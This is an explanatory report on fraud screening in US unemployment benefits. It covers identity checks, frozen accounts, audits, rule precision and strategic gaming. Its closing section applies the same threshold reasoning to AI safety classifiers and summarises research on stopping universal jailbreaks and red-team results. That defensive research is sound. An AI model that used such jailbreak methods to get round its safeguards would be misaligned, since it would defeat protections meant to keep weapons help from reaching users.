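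Failed matches were often more common for women and younger people. With low-quality photos, they were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. When the software compared one photo with another, wrong matches were more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces.

A follow-up study in 2022 found that much of the disparity in failed matches came from poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. Better cameras and lighting would help, but an agency can't control either when claimants photograph themselves at home. The disparities in wrong matches were much larger and appeared even in good photos, so only the software's developers could fix them. Some people's identities may therefore be easier than others' to steal for benefit claims.

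NIST tested the software, not the states' systems, so its results do not show how many claimants lost benefits because of bias. Early on, about 20% of legitimate Californians failed ID.me's checks, well above the rate of failed matches for most of the software, so face matching was probably only part of the problem there. The inspector general also cited GAO's finding that, in two states, Black applicants received PUA at about half the rate of white applicants. GAO offered several possible explanations, including that fraudsters might have used some groups' identities more often.

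Oregon paused its automated checks and compared how often claimants in different demographic groups completed them. It found differences between some groups but could not tell from the study what had caused them. Oregon then contacted claimants and changed its procedures based on what it learned. When the inspector general asked about other states, ETA did not know of any specific efforts to test for bias.

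Eighteen of the 24 contracts did not make clear whether the contractor would compare a selfie with the claimant's own document or search for it among many stored photos, although NIST had found different patterns of bias in the two methods. Fifteen did not cover how to store the data. A leak would be serious because people cannot change their face as they would a stolen password.

The inspector general recommended that ETA ensure states offer clear and fair alternatives to facial recognition, require states to test for bias and report the results, and help them write stronger data protection into contracts. ETA agreed to all three recommendations and promised guidance by the end of September 2023.

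Many states already had some alternative for claimants who could not complete the online check. Depending on the state, they might send documents by post or fax, visit an office, or go through further checks by staff. Some states denied the claim and left the worker to contest the decision. The National Employment Law Project complained that the alternatives were often slower and harder to reach. ID.me had begun offering verification at UPS stores, but people who went there still had to use a computer kiosk.

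In April 2023, the U.S. Department of Labor told states that any online identity check must have a non-digital alternative, such as an in-person check at a job centre. That July it offered states two public services that let claimants verify their identity online through Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service, or in person at a post office. Arkansas tried them first, and Hawaii joined after the Maui wildfires. Critics said Login.gov had failed to meet NIST's standards for checking identity and might also use biased facial recognition.

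Neither the inspector general's memorandum nor the department's letter gave pass rates for these alternatives. In November 2023 the National Employment Law Project was still urging states to record how many workers passed the checks, how many failed and how many were waiting. Without those numbers, a state cannot tell whether a second route helps the people the first one wrongly blocks. In the example of 100 flagged claimants, an in-person check that passed half of the 14 honest people who failed online would save those seven a total of $25,200. If it also passed seven impostors, the state would lose the same amount to them.

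The Department of Labor promised to cover participating states' transaction costs for at least two years, into 2025. In 2026 the department's acting secretary was seeking more money for identity verification, according to FedScoop.

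## Releasing wrongly held claims and checking each screening tool

An agency that stops payments on suspicion of fraud also needs a way to resume paying honest claimants. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had no workable procedure for doing so in September 2020, when it told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit accounts.

### The debit card freeze

EDD paid benefits on Bank of America debit cards. Freezing a card is harsher than an ordinary hold because it also locks up money EDD has already paid, which the claimant may need for that week's rent.

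The bank had been sending EDD lists of suspicious accounts since mid-July. The first list contained almost 66,000 accounts, and another in early September contained more than 150,000. EDD could not show the California State Auditor that it had answered either one. On 18 September the bank sent a list of more than 309,000 accounts that it planned to freeze. EDD agreed to 271,000 of them, added 73,000 of its own, and told the bank to freeze both groups.

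A few days later the bank froze another 53,000 accounts using its own criteria. EDD objected that these differed from EDD's criteria, and by 4 October the bank had released 51,000 of the accounts.

By then, claimants were telling reporters that they could not pay their bills or feed their families. On 5 October, without any analysis to support the request, EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000 accounts, including the 73,000 that EDD itself had picked out. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud. It would unfreeze an account only after EDD had individually verified the claimant's identity.

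Two days later a legislator asked EDD's director who had frozen the cards. The director described the freeze as part of the bank's fraud protection and did not mention EDD's instruction. The confusion made it harder for claimants to find someone who could help. In a letter to the bank's chief executive, published by San Jose Inside, legislators said the bank was telling many of their constituents that EDD had frozen their cards. They also asked why the bank did not unfreeze cards immediately once EDD had cleared the holder.

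EDD sent the bank its first list of verified claimants, with 2,270 names, on 31 October. Two more lists brought the total to about 7,500 by 10 December, or 2% of the 344,000. At the average pace since early October, verifying the rest would have taken about eight years.

### What a release procedure would have needed

Bloomberg Law's *BofA Says $2 Billion Fraudulently Claimed From California Funds* (2020) reported the bank's fraud estimate, which it based on the accounts EDD had asked it to freeze. The estimate averages about $5,800 per account, and the bank appears to have counted every account as fraudulent. But an outside consultant rated 72,000 of them, or 21%, as low risk. At the average amount, their holders had received about $420 million.

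EDD could therefore have asked the bank to release the low-risk accounts first, rather than all accounts at once. If 5% of the low-risk holders were impostors, releasing all 72,000 accounts would have restored up to $397 million to honest claimants and given impostors up to $21 million. The true sums would be smaller, since some holders had presumably spent part of the money before the freeze.

The bank insisted on individual checks even for the low-risk group. If EDD had agreed with the bank before the freeze on what evidence would be enough to release an account, it would have known how many checks it was taking on. To clear 72,000 accounts in 30 days, staff would have had to verify 2,400 a day. Between early October and 10 December, they averaged a little over 100 a day.

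An online check could handle that volume. Colorado began using ID.me in mid-January 2021 for new claimants and people with holds. By March, the state had verified 61,248 identities and paid out $55.3 million that had been on hold, according to The Colorado Sun, a news site. California had used ID.me for new claims since October 2020, and in January the auditor recommended that EDD consider using it for the frozen cards too. EDD replied that it was contacting claimants, including some with frozen cards, about verifying their identity through ID.me.

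EDD also lacked a complete list of the frozen accounts. In early November the bank asked what to do about 104,000 more suspicious accounts. A month later, EDD answered that it had already stopped payments to 99,000 of them. It did not say whether the bank should freeze the money already on those cards, and it did not mention the other 5,000.

A useful list would have shown who froze each account and why, what EDD had asked the claimant to send, and whether the claimant had replied. It would also have recorded when EDD told the bank to release the money and when the bank did so, because a claimant EDD has cleared still can't pay rent with a frozen card. Each case also needed a deadline, so that no account stayed frozen just because nobody had looked at it.

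### Both errors in Colorado's audit

The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's public report, *Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (December 2021), covers fraudulent claims that the state had paid and holds that it had failed to resolve. A legislative committee withheld a second report because its contents could compromise security.

The audit covered March 2020 to April 2021. Colorado Public Radio (2021) reported that an outside firm searched about 842,000 claims for signs of fraud. The auditors lacked access to the labour department's fraud flags, so they used 25 indicators of their own. They found about 8,200 suspicious claims, worth $73.1 million, that the department had paid without identifying them as fraud. The Colorado Sun (2021) gave a breakdown that counts some claims more than once.

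| Reason for suspicion | Claimants | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Several indicators of fraud | 4,354 | $52.7 million |
| Suspicious bank account | 2,919 | $18.5 million |
| In prison or jail | 696 | $5.0 million |
| Dead | 1,065 | $3.9 million |
| Below working age | 18 | $0.1 million |

The department had separately confirmed about $30 million in fraud. Together, the two amounts are about 1.5% of the $6.9 billion that Colorado paid in 2020 alone. That is far below GAO's national estimate of 11% to 15%. But the auditors could find only fraud that matched their indicators, while GAO tried to estimate the total.

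The auditors sent the department 18 claims with suspicious bank accounts to investigate. By the time of the hearing, the department had cleared six and was still working on the other 12, so at most two-thirds were fraudulent. The sample is tiny, but it supports the department's prediction that many of the 8,200 suspicious claims would turn out to be legitimate.

The payments to dead and imprisoned claimants revealed gaps in the department's data. Its supplier of death records drew on Social Security's file, credit agencies and only 15 states. Its national prison data left out Colorado's state prisons. Changing a screen's threshold cannot fix a cross-match when the relevant records are missing.

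The audit's other main finding was that the department had documented a response to only 27% of requests for help with a fraud hold, according to Denver7's *State audit finds Colorado Dept. of Labor and Employment paid $73M*. The department had no evidence of resolving the other 73%, or about 196,000 requests, which implies a total of roughly 268,000.

The department believed it had resolved 192,000 of the 196,000 requests, because its new computer system cleared a hold once ID.me had confirmed the claimant's identity. But nobody had documented the releases, so the auditors could not confirm this. They could have done so if the system had saved the date each time it cleared a hold.

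In cases with recorded dates, the department took an average of seven weeks to resolve a hold. According to The Colorado Sun, it resolved a third of about 70,000 documented cases within a week and another third within 60 days, while 676 claimants waited more than 210 days. Nearly 52,000 people asked for help more than once, including one who sent 112 requests in 46 days. These repeat requests took up staff time that could have gone towards resolving holds.

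Meanwhile the department kept adding flags. It had five anti-fraud measures before the pandemic, 18 fraud triggers by September 2020 and about 70 flags by August 2021. Without complete records of how holds ended, it could not reliably tell which flags were stopping honest claimants.

### Helping the victims of identity theft

People who get tax forms or repayment demands for benefits that impostors claimed in their names also need help. For each victim, EDD staff must investigate the complaint, stop any payments still going to the impostor, and give the false claim a new identification number so that it is no longer attached to the victim's Social Security number. They must also correct the income that EDD reports to the tax authorities.

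The public sent EDD about 6,000 fraud reports in 2019, but by September 2020 it was receiving more than 1,000 a day. EDD's only position for assessing these reports was vacant from July, and it answered fewer than 2% of online reports between April and October. More than 77,000 were waiting in November. By mid-December staff had corrected the records of about 21,000 victims, but EDD had paid almost 597,000 claims for which it could not confirm the claimant's identity.

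Reports could also get lost between units. The person who ran the fraud hotline emailed credible ones to a second unit, which passed them to a third. When the California State Auditor tried to trace two of these reports, the second unit could not find either email and could document its review of only one case. The unit that first read the reports had no power to stop payments, so an impostor could keep collecting while the units forwarded the report.

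The auditor recommended a separate email address for victims and a working group to decide how many staff were needed. In its reply, the California Employment Development Department promised 300 temporary staff by 1 February 2021 to handle calls about tax forms.

Victims' reports are also useful for tuning a screen, because each genuine report identifies a false negative, which is otherwise hard to find. If staff noticed that hundreds of the reported claims shared a feature, they could write a rule to catch others like them. The reports would not give a reliable total of fraudulent claims, because many victims do not know that anyone has used their name, but they would have given EDD thousands of examples of fraud that its checks had missed.

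### Tools that nobody had measured

The California State Auditor's most important criticism was that EDD had not measured how well any of its tools detected fraud. State law required periodic reviews to identify practices that did little to prevent fraud, but EDD could not show that it had done one since 2015. No single unit was responsible for all the tools, which may be why nobody had evaluated them.

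EDD instead pointed to its savings, estimating that it had prevented $7 billion in fraudulent payments in 2020 by stopping 1.6 million claims before paying them. The auditor put the saving on the same claims at $12.8 billion. EDD had started from $17.4 billion, roughly what all 2.2 million suspect claims would have cost at the typical amount, and subtracted the $10.4 billion it had actually paid. But the suspect claims it paid had cost more than twice the typical amount, so the subtraction understated the saving. The auditor's method was better because it valued only the claims that EDD had stopped.

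Even the better estimate assumes that everyone who failed to prove their identity was an impostor, and it cannot show which tools produced the saving. Colorado's figures varied more. In March 2021 its labour department said its flags had prevented $7.5 billion in payments, but in December it put the figure at about $600 million. The two figures may count different things.

Washington's state employment agency published results for one of its tools, a cross-match with jail records. Between March 2015 and July 2016, the cross-match led the agency to deny benefits in nearly 1,500 cases and recover almost $250,000. Legislators could weigh those results against the tool's cost, but they would also need to know how many people it had wrongly matched.

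EDD had no such results for a second identity check that it ran on some people who had already passed ID.me. The second check flagged 352 claims on one day in November 2020. EDD said it was looking for signs of fraud that ID.me was not designed to detect. That is plausible, but EDD had not tested whether the second check caught anyone ID.me had missed, and EDD began by asking claimants for much the same documents as ID.me had.

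There was no weekly supplement that November, so under the threshold rule, a hold that did $1,000 of harm to each honest claimant was worthwhile only if at least 18% of the claims were fraudulent, or 64 of the 352. EDD could have followed up that one day's flags and had a rough estimate of the fraud rate within weeks.

### How to measure each rule

The auditor suggested checking what happened to the claims each tool flagged and looking at fraudulent claims the tools had missed. For the first check, an agency needs a log that records, for each flagged claim, the rule that flagged it, the date, what happened to the payment, the final outcome and the date of release. Claimants who never reply should have their own category, so that the agency does not automatically count them as impostors.

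The table gives invented results for three rules.

| Rule | Claims flagged | Impostors | Legitimate | No reply | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead person's Social Security number | 1,000 | 700 | 100 | 200 | 70% to 90% |
| Address shared by many claimants | 5,000 | 600 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 12% to 52% |
| Middle initial does not match | 20,000 | 40 | 17,000 | 2,960 | 0.2% to 15% |

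The lower figure assumes that everyone who did not reply was honest, and the higher figure assumes that they were all impostors. If the break-even point is 18%, the agency should keep the first rule and drop the third, regardless of how many non-responders were honest, but it can't yet decide about the second.

To settle that, staff could investigate a random 100 of the 2,000 people who did not reply to the second rule's requests. If 30 are impostors, the estimate for the whole group is 600, which brings the total to 1,200 and the rule's precision to 24%. Allowing for sampling error, the precision is between about 20% and 28%, so the rule appears worth keeping.

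But several rules may flag the same claim, and switching one off releases only the claims that no other rule would stop. Suppose other rules also flag 700 of those 1,200 impostors and 300 of the 3,800 honest claimants. The address rule is then the only rule stopping the remaining 500 impostors and 3,500 honest claimants. Its precision on those claims is 12.5%, below the break-even point, so the agency should drop it after all. The agency can detect this overlap only if its log lists every rule that a claim set off, not just the first.

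The log can also show how long honest claimants wait when each rule flags them. A rule whose false positives take a day to clear does much less harm than one whose false positives take two months, so it can be worth keeping even if it is less precise. Colorado could not make this comparison properly because it had recorded both a start and an end date for only 26% of requests about holds.

A log of flagged claims can't show how much fraud the rules missed. To estimate that, the agency has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims as thoroughly as if they were suspicious. Suppose it pays 100,000 unflagged claims, checks 400 of them and finds eight impostors. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests about 2,000 impostors among all the unflagged claims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 600 to 3,400. If the flagged claims contain another 2,000 impostors, the screen is catching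 about half of all impostors, though the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Checking more unflagged claims would narrow that range.

The U.S. Department of Labor had suggested something similar in its April 2020 instructions for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which gave random audits of claims as an example of the precautions it expected states to take. The routine audits of regular claims also identify the causes of errors, as the California State Auditor acknowledged, but they do not test each fraud rule, and they miss most claims that are held and later paid. An agency would have to add the rule log and its own sample of flagged claims.

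### What became of the recommendations

EDD agreed to all seven of the auditor's fraud recommendations, though only in principle to the one for a central anti-fraud unit. It said that in December 2020 it had set up a central record of the lists it exchanged with Bank of America. In a status report for legislators the following May, the California State Auditor (2021) confirmed that EDD had obtained a full list of frozen accounts. By an October hearing, the California State Auditor (2021) had rated five of the fraud recommendations fully implemented, one partially implemented and one pending.

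The auditor had also asked the Legislature to require EDD to assess its tools regularly, starting in January 2022, and drop any that lacked clear evidence of effectiveness. EDD tested its Thomson Reuters software but published no error rates, so outsiders could not tell how many honest people it stopped.

EDD still struggled to pay claims on time after carrying out most of the recommendations. California Insider's *California’s Employment Department Listed as ‘High Risk’ by State Auditor* reported that the auditor later put EDD on the state's list of high-risk agencies, partly for this reason. Over five months, people seeking help with a claim had called an average of three to eight times a week.

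Colorado's labour department also had no outstanding recommendations from performance audits at the end of June 2025, down from two a year earlier, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Annual Report* (2025). The report covers recommendations made between July 2019 and June 2024, a period that includes the 2021 audit. However, the auditor relies partly on agencies' own reports, and a department can adopt a written procedure for fraud holds without resolving the holds any faster.

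The department's accounts were in worse shape, with six financial recommendations outstanding in June 2025, up from two. Colorado Politics' *Colorado auditor finds serious issues with labor agency’s unemployment insurance accounting* (March 2026) reported that the department had overestimated what it owed claimants by $1.5 billion. The auditors classified the accounting problems as a material weakness, their most serious category.

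A 2025 law (*Colorado Statutes*, 2025) requires the state auditor to examine whether the unemployment insurance division does its job effectively. That audit could repeat the 2021 count of requests about fraud holds and show whether the department now records how each one ends.

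## Retuning when fraudsters adapt

A log of flagged claims shows how well each rule worked against recent fraud. Fraudsters then change their methods, so a suitable threshold can become outdated within months.

The screen in an earlier example catches 90% of fraudulent claims and flags 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 12% of them fraudulent, it flags 1,080 fraudulent claims and 440 legitimate ones. If fraudsters then learn enough to halve the catch rate to 45%, the screen flags only 540 fraudulent claims but still flags the same 440 legitimate ones, because honest claimants have no reason to behave differently. Precision falls from 71% to 55%.

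The total number of flags also falls, from 1,520 to 980. An official could mistake this for a drop in fraud when the agency is paying 660 fraudulent claims instead of 120. Regular checks on a random sample of unflagged claims would reveal the mistake.

### How fraudsters find the weak points

A fraudster can learn what passes by filing claims and seeing which ones the state pays. Fraudsters also share what works. DOL OIG described a man who recruited accomplices on social media and sent them advice on posing as a bank's customers to obtain their benefit cards. Members of another group, one of whom filed claims from the United Kingdom, exchanged stolen identities over encrypted messaging services and hid their locations.

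Fraudsters also move to the programme with the weakest checks. In 2020 that was PUA. EDD told the California State Auditor that PUA accounted for about 92% of the $10.4 billion it had paid on claims with unconfirmed identities, although it gave the auditor no support for that figure.

Other groups spread their claims across states. In March 2026 a court sentenced a Pennsylvania man for his part in a scheme to steal more than $5 million from 30 unemployment programmes and two federal programmes for businesses. Some fraudsters bypass the screen. In Michigan, four people working for the unemployment agency removed fraud flags from claims and altered the records, which released more than $2.8 million. Changing the threshold would not have stopped them, but a record of who removed each flag could have exposed them sooner.

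### The end of automatic backdating

For the first months of the pandemic, EDD backdated new claims automatically, partly to save staff time. Even after the $600 weekly supplement ended in late July 2020, someone whose claim was backdated could still collect the full total of $10,200 in supplement payments.

New claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) rose unexpectedly in August and early September, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office. In early September, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) began requiring a separate request for backdated payments, and PUA claims then fell considerably. EDD credited the change with stopping over 980,000 potentially fraudulent claims. The California State Auditor thought the change might have deterred fraud but could not establish a direct link.

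The auditor was right to be cautious, because the address holds, the card freeze, the two-week closure and ID.me all came at about the same time, and any of them could have reduced the number of claims. If the 980,000 were claims that nobody filed, EDD also had no way to check how many would have been fraudulent. Some honest people may have given up when they learned they had to make a second request.

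The change probably deterred some fraud, since it removed more than $10,000 from what an impostor could collect automatically. EDD could have tested this by comparing California with states that were still backdating claims automatically. EDD told the auditor that federal officials later advised all states to stop, so the comparison was presumably possible for a time.

Ending automatic backdating also did less harm to honest claimants than many of EDD's identity checks. It reduced the reward for fraud without stopping anyone's current payments, though people owed money for earlier weeks had to do more to get it.

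### The missing prison cross-match

Unlike most other states, California also did not check unemployment claims against incarceration records. In a 2016 survey, 35 states reported using state prison records for this check, and 28 reported using county jail records. EDD told the Legislature in 2018, 2019 and June 2020 that it was considering a similar check. But the head of its investigation division, who had held the job since April 2016, was unaware of any discussions with the state prison department before 2020.

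An EDD investigator asked the prison department for data in August 2020. The department replied that the law prevented it from sharing most of the information, and the two agencies did not sign an agreement until December. By then, nine district attorneys had announced that a federal comparison had matched about 35,000 claims to state prisoners. EDD had paid $400 million on 21,000 of them.

After adding local jail records and claims from later months, EDD estimated that it had paid about $810 million to roughly 45,000 claimants whose details matched prisoners' records, an average of $18,000 each. Most of the claims were for PUA.

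A match does not prove fraud. Someone who spent a week in jail might have been entitled to benefits for the rest of the month, and an outsider could have used a prisoner's identity without the prisoner knowing. But with $18,000 at stake, holding the matched claims would have been justified if more than about 5% of them were fraudulent, even if each hold on an honest claimant did $1,000 of harm.

Federal prison records alone would have missed most of these claims. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's 2026 audit, *COVID-19*, put nationwide payments linked to federal prisoners' Social Security numbers at $267.3 million. California's figure covers a shorter period but is three times as large because it includes people in state prisons and local jails.

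Once a state starts checking prison records, fraudsters will presumably switch to other identities, and the check will catch fewer claims. An agency that judged the check only by how many claims it caught might then drop it, which would make prisoners' identities useful to fraudsters again. A cheap check that stops few honest people is therefore worth keeping even when it catches few fraudulent claims. This argument is much weaker for a rule like EDD's middle-initial check, which stopped many honest people.

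### One legitimate claim against a hundred fraudulent ones

Suppose a screen lets through only 2% of fraudulent claims. A fraudster who files 100 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of passing, has an 87% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98^100) and gets two through on average. A legitimate claimant files one claim and can't try again under another name if the screen wrongly flags it.

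Tightening the screen helps less when the fraudster can file more claims. If the agency halves the pass rate to 1%, a fraudster who files 200 claims still has an 87% chance of at least one success. The cost of each attempt limits this strategy. If a successful claim pays $10,000, each attempt at the original 2% pass rate is worth $200 on average, so filing more claims remains profitable as long as a stolen identity and the time to use it cost less than that.

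The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If all 100 claims share the same flaw, one rule may stop every one of them. But a fraudster who learns from each attempt will succeed more often than calculated. On average, the first success comes on the 50th try. If the fraudster then copies that claim and half of the next 50 succeed, 26 claims get through instead of two.

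The agency can reduce this advantage by linking claims that share a device, address or bank account. Suppose it pays no more than five claims into one account and holds the rest. The chance that at least one of five claims gets through is 10%. To get back to 87%, the fraudster needs 20 accounts. Five attempts are worth $1,000 on average, so the scheme loses money if each new account costs more than that to set up. Linking also lets staff check connected claims as soon as they confirm that one is fraudulent.

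Honest claimants also share bank accounts, addresses and computers. A limit of five might suit bank accounts, which few unrelated people share, but would be far too low for a homeless shelter's address or a public library's computers. A shared address is usually a reason to check a claim, but rarely enough to deny it.

A state that looks only at its own claims will also miss links to other states. A group that files three claims in each of 30 states makes 90 attempts, but no state sees more than three. Straight Arrow News' *$45.6 billion in COVID-19 unemployment payments identified potentially fraudulent* gives the inspector general's breakdown of suspicious payments between March 2020 and April 2022. Of these, $29.0 billion went to people claiming in several states and $16.3 billion to claims with suspicious email accounts. Less than 1% involved the Social Security numbers of dead people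 or federal prisoners.

A follow-up audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2025) found that seven of the ten states it tested had confirmed fraud by some people who claimed in several states. It also found that the federal agency overseeing the programme had done little to make sure states dealt with these claims. States can compare claims through the Integrity Data Hub, a shared database run by their national association. EDD agreed in 2020 to share data through it.

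### How a stricter screen raises costs for honest people

Researchers call the general problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other sees the rule and can change what the rule measures, with some effort or expense. The paper's example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books without reading them.

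The first player does best by choosing the rule that will be most accurate after people react to it. Hardt and colleagues tested this approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when spammers changed their reviews only a little and the researchers had misestimated the spammers' costs. They also proved that when costs follow no simple pattern, the best rule can be computationally hard to find, even approximately. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that are only better than similar alternatives, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

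*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average cost that a deserving person would have to incur to be accepted. Under the paper's assumptions, an institution that becomes more accurate by raising its pass mark against gaming always increases this burden.

In an invented example, an agency scores claims from 0 to 100. A claim's score is the percentage of claims with the same features that are legitimate, so raising the pass mark makes the screen stricter. Being paid is worth $2,000 to every claimant. Raising a score costs $100 a point, both for honest people getting documents and for impostors forging them.

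| Original score | Honest claimants | Impostors | Cost of reaching 50 | Cost of reaching 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 900 | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

With a pass mark of 50, the agency pays 960 honest claimants and 140 impostors before anyone adapts. Once people learn the rule, everyone with a score of 40 spends $1,000 to pass, and the agency pays 1,000 honest claimants and 200 impostors. If the agency raises the pass mark to 70, that group gives up because passing would cost more than it is worth, and the agency again pays 960 honest claimants and 140 impostors. But the 60 honest people with a score of 60, who used to pass without spending anything, now have to spend $1,000 each. The social burden rises from $98 to $275 per honest claimant.

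The proof by Milli and colleagues assumes that everyone knows the rule and acts in their own interest. It also assumes that people can change only how they look to the screen, that looking more deserving always costs more, and that looking less deserving is free. In the model, two people with the same score face the same costs, whether or not they are honest.

Equal costs are the least realistic of these assumptions for unemployment claims. If raising a score costs honest people $20 a point and impostors still pay $100, all 1,020 honest claimants now find it worthwhile to reach a pass mark of 70, while the number of successful impostors stays at 140. The burden is only $55. If the costs are reversed, all 280 impostors pass, and the only people the stricter screen stops are 60 honest claimants.

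The evidence an agency asks for can matter more than how strict the agency is. A good check requires something that an honest claimant already has and an impostor would struggle to get. But an organised group can reuse the same forgery methods on hundreds of claims, while an honest person with no passport or internet connection may struggle to pass even once.

The burden can also fall unequally. Milli and colleagues examined about 300,000 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. In their model, raising the minimum score for a loan therefore widened the gap between what creditworthy Black and white applicants had to spend to qualify.

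Milli and colleagues recommend a compromise between ignoring gaming and maximizing accuracy. One of their examples is disaster aid, where people in need can't manage a demanding application but fraudsters use up money meant for them. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets an institution control this trade-off.

They also suggest raising the pass mark gradually, because people take time to learn how a rule works. That would suit an agency whose claimants adapt slowly. In California, where PUA claims jumped within weeks, a gradual increase might have let a lot of fraud through.

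### Secrecy and the claimant's right to a reason

Agencies often keep their rules secret to slow this learning. The California State Auditor put some of its observations about suspicious addresses in a confidential letter to EDD's managers so that its public report would not help fraudsters.

Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Suppose an agency flags claims backdated by more than a secret number of weeks, from 1 to 32. A fraudster who halves the range with each test claim can find the limit in five attempts. Hardt and colleagues accept, though, that some classifiers may work well only if they stay secret.

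Secrecy helps more when fraudsters can easily change what a rule measures. If they know that the state flags the sixth claim at an address, they can stop at five. Knowing that it checks death records helps them little, because they still need a living person's identity. But fraudsters can discover rules like the address limit by testing, so the agency has to keep changing even secret ones.

Claimants, however, need to know why the agency suspects them, and Michigan's generic emails did not include the reason. A useful notice would identify the disputed fact and the evidence that would settle it. For instance, the agency could tell a claimant that someone else had claimed under the same Social Security number and ask for proof of identity, without revealing the threshold or the other rules.

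An impostor would receive the same notice and learn something from it, but that matters less if the evidence is hard to forge. Agencies could also publish each tool's error rates, which would let legislators judge the screen without showing fraudsters how to pass it. Developers of AI models also have to choose between visible and invisible safeguards.

### How benefit fraud had changed by 2026

The best recent evidence on unemployment fraud comes from an early 2026 survey that received usable responses from 34 state agencies (Evermore and Parker, 2026, *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*). The agencies described fraud as more organised and more automated than before the pandemic, and more likely to target several states at once. Using stolen identities remained the most common method.

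Several newer methods look like responses to particular checks. Some fraudsters invent employers, which can make a claimant appear to have earned wages. Others create accounts well before they use them, or wait until the state has approved a real person's claim and then try to redirect the payments. An identity check at the start of a claim would not stop this redirection, because the original claimant is genuine.

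Many states said they now flag most suspected fraud before paying, and that only a small portion of overpayments go to organised fraudsters and identity thieves. That would be a large improvement since 2020, but the survey relies on the agencies' own figures, which leave out undetected fraud and may count some honest people's flagged claims as fraud caught before payment. The agencies acknowledged false positives, and several said that without enough staff to review flagged claims, legitimate payments would be late.

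A California case shows how fraudsters got past identity checks. In November 2025 courts sentenced three members of a group that had filed at least 357 fraudulent claims between August 2020 and August 2022 and stolen at least $4.8 million, according to DOL OIG. The group got claims through ID.me by using counterfeit driving licences with the victims' details and its own members' faces. The scheme began two months before EDD introduced ID.me, so the group presumably adapted to the new check.

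Those were real people's faces, and a small group has a limited number of them. Comparing photos across claims could have revealed the same person under several names, although such searches carry the risks of bias that the inspector general raised about facial recognition. AI-generated faces could make these links harder to find, because each claim could use a different face.

There is little official evidence on how often this happens. Evermore and Parker list AI among the emerging methods that states reported and say AI-assisted fraud is growing more sophisticated, but give no figures. Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, quotes an official from the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office, who said that criminals are turning to AI to commit fraud and the government is turning to it to fight them.

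Federal pressure on states has increased. Winnipeg Free Press' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026) reported in June that the Department of Labor had ordered states to act against fraud or risk losing administrative funds. The department blamed weak identity verification, among other failings, and singled out California, Illinois and New York. The California governor's office replied that the state did better than others at addressing fraud. Withholding the funds could weaken fraud control, because states need them to pay the staff who review flagged claims.

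## Setting the threshold of an AI safety classifier

A company that runs a safety classifier usually knows less about its users than a benefits agency knows about its claimants. At worst, a false negative could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures for both false positives and false negatives and explained how it chose its thresholds.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

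*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system's main target was the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to almost any harmful question in a field. An untrained person would need many correct answers to make such a weapon, so a trick that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

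Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each category. Anthropic also translates the examples, rewords them or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers don't learn to recognise only one phrasing. It trains the classifiers on all of these examples and on ordinary harmless requests.

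Two classifiers, both language models, screen each conversation. One checks the user's message. The other scores the answer as Claude writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped them.

Adding examples based on the list of harmless topics improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that can't tell chemistry homework from weapons work needs a high threshold to avoid refusing students, which lets more attacks through.

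### The first thresholds

Anthropic's prototype prioritized catching attacks. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and few customers would pay for a service that refused so many of their requests.

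For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues first set three limits on false positives. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could wrongly flag at most 5% of single requests and raise the false positive rate on longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it could raise the rate by at most 5 points.

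Unlike the threshold rule for unemployment claims, a limit doesn't require the developer to quantify the harm of a chemical attack. But it still implies a weight on that harm, because the developer chooses to miss any attack that it could catch only by exceeding the limit.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that 86% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with the new version. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

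The fall in refusals from 44% to 0.38 percentage points overstates the improvement because the new version blocked a narrower range of topics. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's wider rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

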